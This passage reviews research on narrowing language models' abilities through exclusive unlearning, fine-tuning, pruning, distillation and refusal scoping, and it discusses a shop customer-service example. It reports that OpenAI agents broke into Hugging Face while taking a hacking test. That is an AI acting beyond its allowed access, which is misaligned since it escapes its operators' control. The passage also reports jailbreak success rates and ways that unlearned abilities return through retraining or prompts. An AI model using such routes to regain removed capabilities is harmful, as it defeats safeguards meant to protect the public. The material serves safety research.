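The material developers choose to keep has to cover more than the final task. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a randomly initialised model on only the instructions and answers they wanted to preserve. The model never learned to produce basic language and scored nearly 0%. A developer would have to add enough ordinary text to teach the model a language, and that text would also teach it many other things.

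A narrow skill may also depend on simpler skills that the developer would not think to include. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task. A small network receives a string of zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions of the task each involve four positions, and a hard version involves all 16.

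Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks may have solved the four easy versions first and then combined the answers.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is fairly contrived, and that developers can train some specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text. But if a developer trains a model only on the wanted task and it performs poorly, they may not know which missing material is responsible. Casper points out that a model could learn to do harm from approved material that seems benign.

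### Fine-tuning on the wanted tasks

Fine-tuning a general model on the wanted tasks takes much less compute, but it doesn't reliably make the model's other abilities fade, because it rewards good performance on those tasks without penalising any other ability. Kotha and colleagues showed in 2023 that people can extract abilities a model learned earlier and did not use in fine-tuning.

Image detectors may lose little of their earlier ability to locate objects after narrow fine-tuning. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) tested fine-tuned detectors on 752 categories of object outside the new task, 61 of which the original models had learned to detect. For those 61, coverage (roughly the share of objects that a detector still located) fell by only 2.8 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on the detector's design.

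Fine-tuning a language model can remove abilities that developers want to keep. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared abilities from pretraining with those from post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. After fine-tuning, scores on tests of pretrained abilities, such as MMLU, hardly changed, while scores on a test of following instructions fell by about 8 to 15 points. The more an ability had improved in post-training, the more it declined in fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move a model back towards its state before post-training.

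This is unhelpful for safety because a model learns much of its hazardous knowledge in pretraining and learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on medical instructions, all four became more likely to answer harmful questions, as expected.

Fine-tuning sometimes causes severe losses. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that it caused a collapse on at least one other benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. For example, training a Qwen model on medicine drastically reduced its mathematical reasoning. But the developer doesn't choose which abilities collapse, and has no reason to expect the dangerous ones to be among them. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that fine-tuning mostly reuses and reweights structures already in the pretrained model, which would help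 explain why so many abilities survive.

### Forgetting everything else

Sasaki and colleagues add a penalty on everything outside the retain set. Their method, exclusive unlearning, has the model generate its own text and then trains it to become less confident about that text. The full loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

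Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives text $x$, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and preservation. The first term resembles gradient ascent, but its examples come from the model instead of a forget set. It pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a text of $T$ tokens, the term can't fall below $-T\log V$, whereas gradient ascent on a fixed forget set has no lower bound.

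The researchers ran this for 10,000 steps, using four generated texts per step. They also added a check that returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish when the finished model's predictions for a request are close enough to uniform.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B with a medical retain set. The jailbreaks combined harmful questions with 20 kinds of prompt that none of the methods had trained on.

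| Model | Medical questions correct | Harmful questions that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned on medical data only | 45.0% | 9.0% | 60.3% |
| Unlearning with 40,000 harmful examples | 47.0% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Exclusive unlearning | 44.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exclusive unlearning resisted jailbreaks much better than unlearning with harmful examples, and reduced medical ability only slightly. Sasaki and colleagues explain this using the model's activations. A jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful question look more like those for an ordinary request. Unlearning from harmful examples leaves responses to ordinary requests intact, so some jailbreaks still work. They are less likely to work after exclusive unlearning because it also damages the model's responses to most ordinary requests.

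The model kept some ability outside medicine. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 18.5% to zero, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 70.5% to 57.4% (guessing would give 25%). Many of the general requests it could still answer concerned health or biology, which are close to the retained subject. The harmful questions in the tests produced activations far from those for medical text. Questions about poisons or pathogens may produce activations much closer to them, so a medical keep-list could preserve some of the most dangerous knowledge.

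The forgetting was also easy to reverse. After further fine-tuning on 400 examples of general instructions, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses harmful capabilities but does not fully erase them.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network that the wanted task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues score each part, such as a neuron, by how much its deletion changes the average loss $L$ on the wanted task:

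$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\big]\Big|.$$

The original parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with part $g$ deleted. The method removes the lowest-scoring parts, then briefly trains the remaining network on the wanted task to repair the damage.

Pruning a network down to the wanted ability would remove unwanted abilities cleanly if each ability had its own neurons. In networks trained on two unrelated versions of the odd-or-even task, the two abilities often shared neurons. Even after the researchers pruned as much as they could while keeping the wanted ability recoverable, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted one too. How much came back varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting points.

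They got a better result by first training the network with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty, and adds nothing once both weights are zero. The weights of a neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task therefore tend to shrink toward zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted ability in the network they examined, however much they pruned.

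They then pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, this gave better predictions than training a new small model from scratch or having one imitate a larger Llama model. But after enough further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as using the scores to choose them. Llama's neurons apparently don't divide neatly into some for Python and others for everything else.

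Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the Llama models had lost outside Python. Their experiment shows that pruning can produce a good small specialist model, but that model might still contain a good deal of information about viruses.

### Distillation into a fresh or damaged network

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models. A student that starts with random parameters learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it may not acquire an ability that the teacher never displays.

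In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the student's starting point matters. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, aiming to remove the Korean later, and trained an ideal version for comparison on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages.

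The two models behaved alike, but when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized student trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Testing only the models' outputs would therefore not have distinguished suppressing a capability from coming much closer to removing it.

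Developers don't normally have an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to the original model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The student was harder to retrain than the unlearned teacher with all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. The benefit depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations, and distillation helped less than it did with a better teacher.

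Distilling into a fresh network amounts to training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model without erasing it completely:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model disappears, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a parameter of 0.5 combined with noise of −0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.188$. The damaged network then learns from the unlearned one until it recovers at least 95% of the wanted performance or has gone through the pretraining data once.

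More damage made the unwanted ability harder to restore, but repairing the wanted abilities then took more computation. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation.

On WMDP, UNDO made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to retraining on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text for distillation, equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

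UNDO's first step needs a forget set. Labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data can be enough, but the developer has to know what to remove, such as Korean or multiplication. UNDO is therefore a form of active scoping. A developer could make it passive by using exclusive unlearning for the first step. In principle, the combined method would need no forget set and its forgetting would last, but neither paper tests this. The distilled model would also keep any harmful ability that exclusive unlearning had left intact.

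### Refusing requests outside the scope

Many companies want a model to stay on topic but don't need it to forget anything. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, mention shopping bots that give coding advice. They tested ways to make a model accept certain kinds of request and refuse all others, which they call scoping.

Most of these methods need examples of requests to refuse as well as requests to accept. The refused requests can be merely irrelevant rather than harmful, so a developer can collect plenty without anticipating any particular harm. This protects against unanticipated harms only if the model also refuses kinds of requests that were not among the examples.

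The table gives results for Mistral-7B. In one experiment, the model was supposed to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and writing stories. In the other, it was supposed to accept only mathematics and programming tasks. The new kinds of request were general questions and everyday instructions. A probe is a small separate network that uses the model's activations to determine whether the model should answer.

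| Method | Language tasks wrongly refused | New kinds refused | Maths and programming wrongly refused | New kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With every method except the written instruction, models refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds used in training. For new kinds, the rate ranged from 28% to 96%, and the methods with the highest refusal rates also tended to make models refuse legitimate requests more often. Fine-tuning worked considerably better when the examples to refuse were more varied. Circuit breaking resisted adversarial prompts better than the other methods but was hard to tune.

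None of this shows that the model lost an ability. A probe doesn't change the model, and the other training methods altered only the parameters that LoRA adds. Anyone who could delete them could restore the original model. As with other kinds of suppression, refusal may be enough for a model that a company keeps private and monitors, but it gives less protection if the model might misuse its abilities without being asked.

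### A customer-service model

Suppose an online household goods shop wants a model to answer customers. Its keep-list covers tracking orders, arranging refunds, answering product questions and reading the shop's policies, all in English and Spanish. The developer collects examples of each, applies exclusive unlearning and distils the result into a fresh network.

The list excludes virology, writing software exploits and planning a robbery. It also excludes many harmful abilities that the developer has never considered, if they have little in common with customer service. To check, the developer could test the model on harmless subjects that played no part in the training, such as chess and Roman history. If the model has lost nearly all of these, and a little retraining doesn't bring them back, it has probably also lost most unidentified abilities that are equally unrelated to customer service.

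Harmful abilities closely related to the model's job are much harder to exclude. A model that explains which cleaning products are dangerous to mix also tells a poisoner which ones to use. If it can write a convincing message about a late parcel, it can also write one that tricks customers into giving away their card details. Calming an angry customer requires some skill at persuasion, which the model could use to talk people out of refunds they are owed. The developer can train it to refuse obvious abuses, but can't remove the underlying abilities without making it bad at its job.

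A keep-list also does little about unwanted tendencies. As with LAT, if the approved examples contain flattery, training will reinforce it. Someone has to check the examples for unwanted behaviour, and may overlook kinds that nobody has thought of.

### General assistants and narrow deployments

A keep-list for a general assistant would have to include chemistry lessons, programming, biology homework and persuasive writing. Models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge in harmful ways, so the list would preserve much of the knowledge needed for many harms. Users' legitimate requests are also too varied for anyone to list. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that exclusive unlearning suits specialised products better, because it requires a clear definition of the abilities to keep.

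Supporters of passive scoping can reply that the riskiest jobs don't need a general assistant. A bank could connect only a narrow model to its payment system. If that model misbehaved, or an attacker took control of it, it would have fewer skills to do damage with. This is a good reason to use narrow models where a company gives a model access to something valuable.

Specifying what to keep does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, since a person who wants help with a weapon can use a general assistant instead of the bank's model. Some high-stakes work also requires dangerous abilities. Vaccine researchers need virology, and security testers need to know how attacks work. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so any sensible keep-list would have included hacking.

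Narrow models may also be less capable. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any field are currently general ones. Developers should be able to extract the mechanisms they need if these systems rely on many separate ones for different tasks. But if the systems rely on a single general method of reasoning, a narrow model might never be as good, and a company wanting the best performance would have to accept the unwanted abilities too.

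### Abilities regained from documents and tools

Even a model that never learned a subject may be able to use information about it supplied in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) calls this "ununlearning" and argues that it can defeat even exact unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for instance, could use information from scientific abstracts included in the prompt.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading unlearning methods often made models bad at using the removed information even when the prompt stated the correct answer. The paper treats this as a defect and offers versions of the methods that preserve the ability. It is a defect for a company that has removed a customer's old address from its model and later receives it again in a message, but a developer worried about weapons would welcome the same effect.

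*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that five worked examples in the prompt failed to restore what a model had unlearned. Its score stayed at almost zero, compared with 78.9 before unlearning. But the model also scored zero on material it was supposed to keep, so it may have been too damaged to learn from a prompt. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), less damaged models recovered much, but not all, of the unlearned knowledge when taught again. Models that had unlearned more stayed further below their original level.

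The shop's model can't avoid this problem because it has to read policies and product descriptions written after it was trained, so its keep-list includes learning from new documents. A customer could paste in a page of chemistry and ask for an explanation, and how well the model explained it would depend on how much general reasoning it had retained.

Tools can also restore abilities. If the model can search the web, it can look up the subjects it has lost, and if it can send questions to a general model, it can use that model's abilities. But developers can control tools much more precisely than they can control what a model has learned. Ordinary software can enforce an allow-list, much as in computer security, that limits the shop's model to its order database and policy documents and blocks every other connection.

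### The cost of a narrow model

Distillation takes far more compute than the brief further training that most unlearning methods use. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra compute is small for companies that already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because they can unlearn first. However, a company with many narrow products would need a separate model for each and would have to update them as the jobs changed. If the shop started selling in France, its developer could repeat the distillation with French on the list or teach French to the existing model. Teaching the existing model would take less compute, but the result with 400 examples suggests that even a little further training can restore abilities that exclusive unlearning had only suppressed.

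Passive scoping can also remove knowledge that protects people. A customer might write that a child has swallowed drain cleaner. If the model has lost its medical knowledge and the system returns a fixed refusal, the customer won't be told to call for help. A model that knows nothing about fraud may not recognise a stolen account. A model that has never encountered manipulation may be easier to manipulate, as some models trained without toxic text have been.

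The developer can add emergencies and fraud to the list, but only after thinking of them. Passive scoping still requires foresight, because the developer has to anticipate every ability the model will need. Omissions are usually easier to notice than hidden dangers, since customers complain when a model can't help them. But some needs are rare, and someone may be hurt before the developer discovers that the model can't recognise an emergency.
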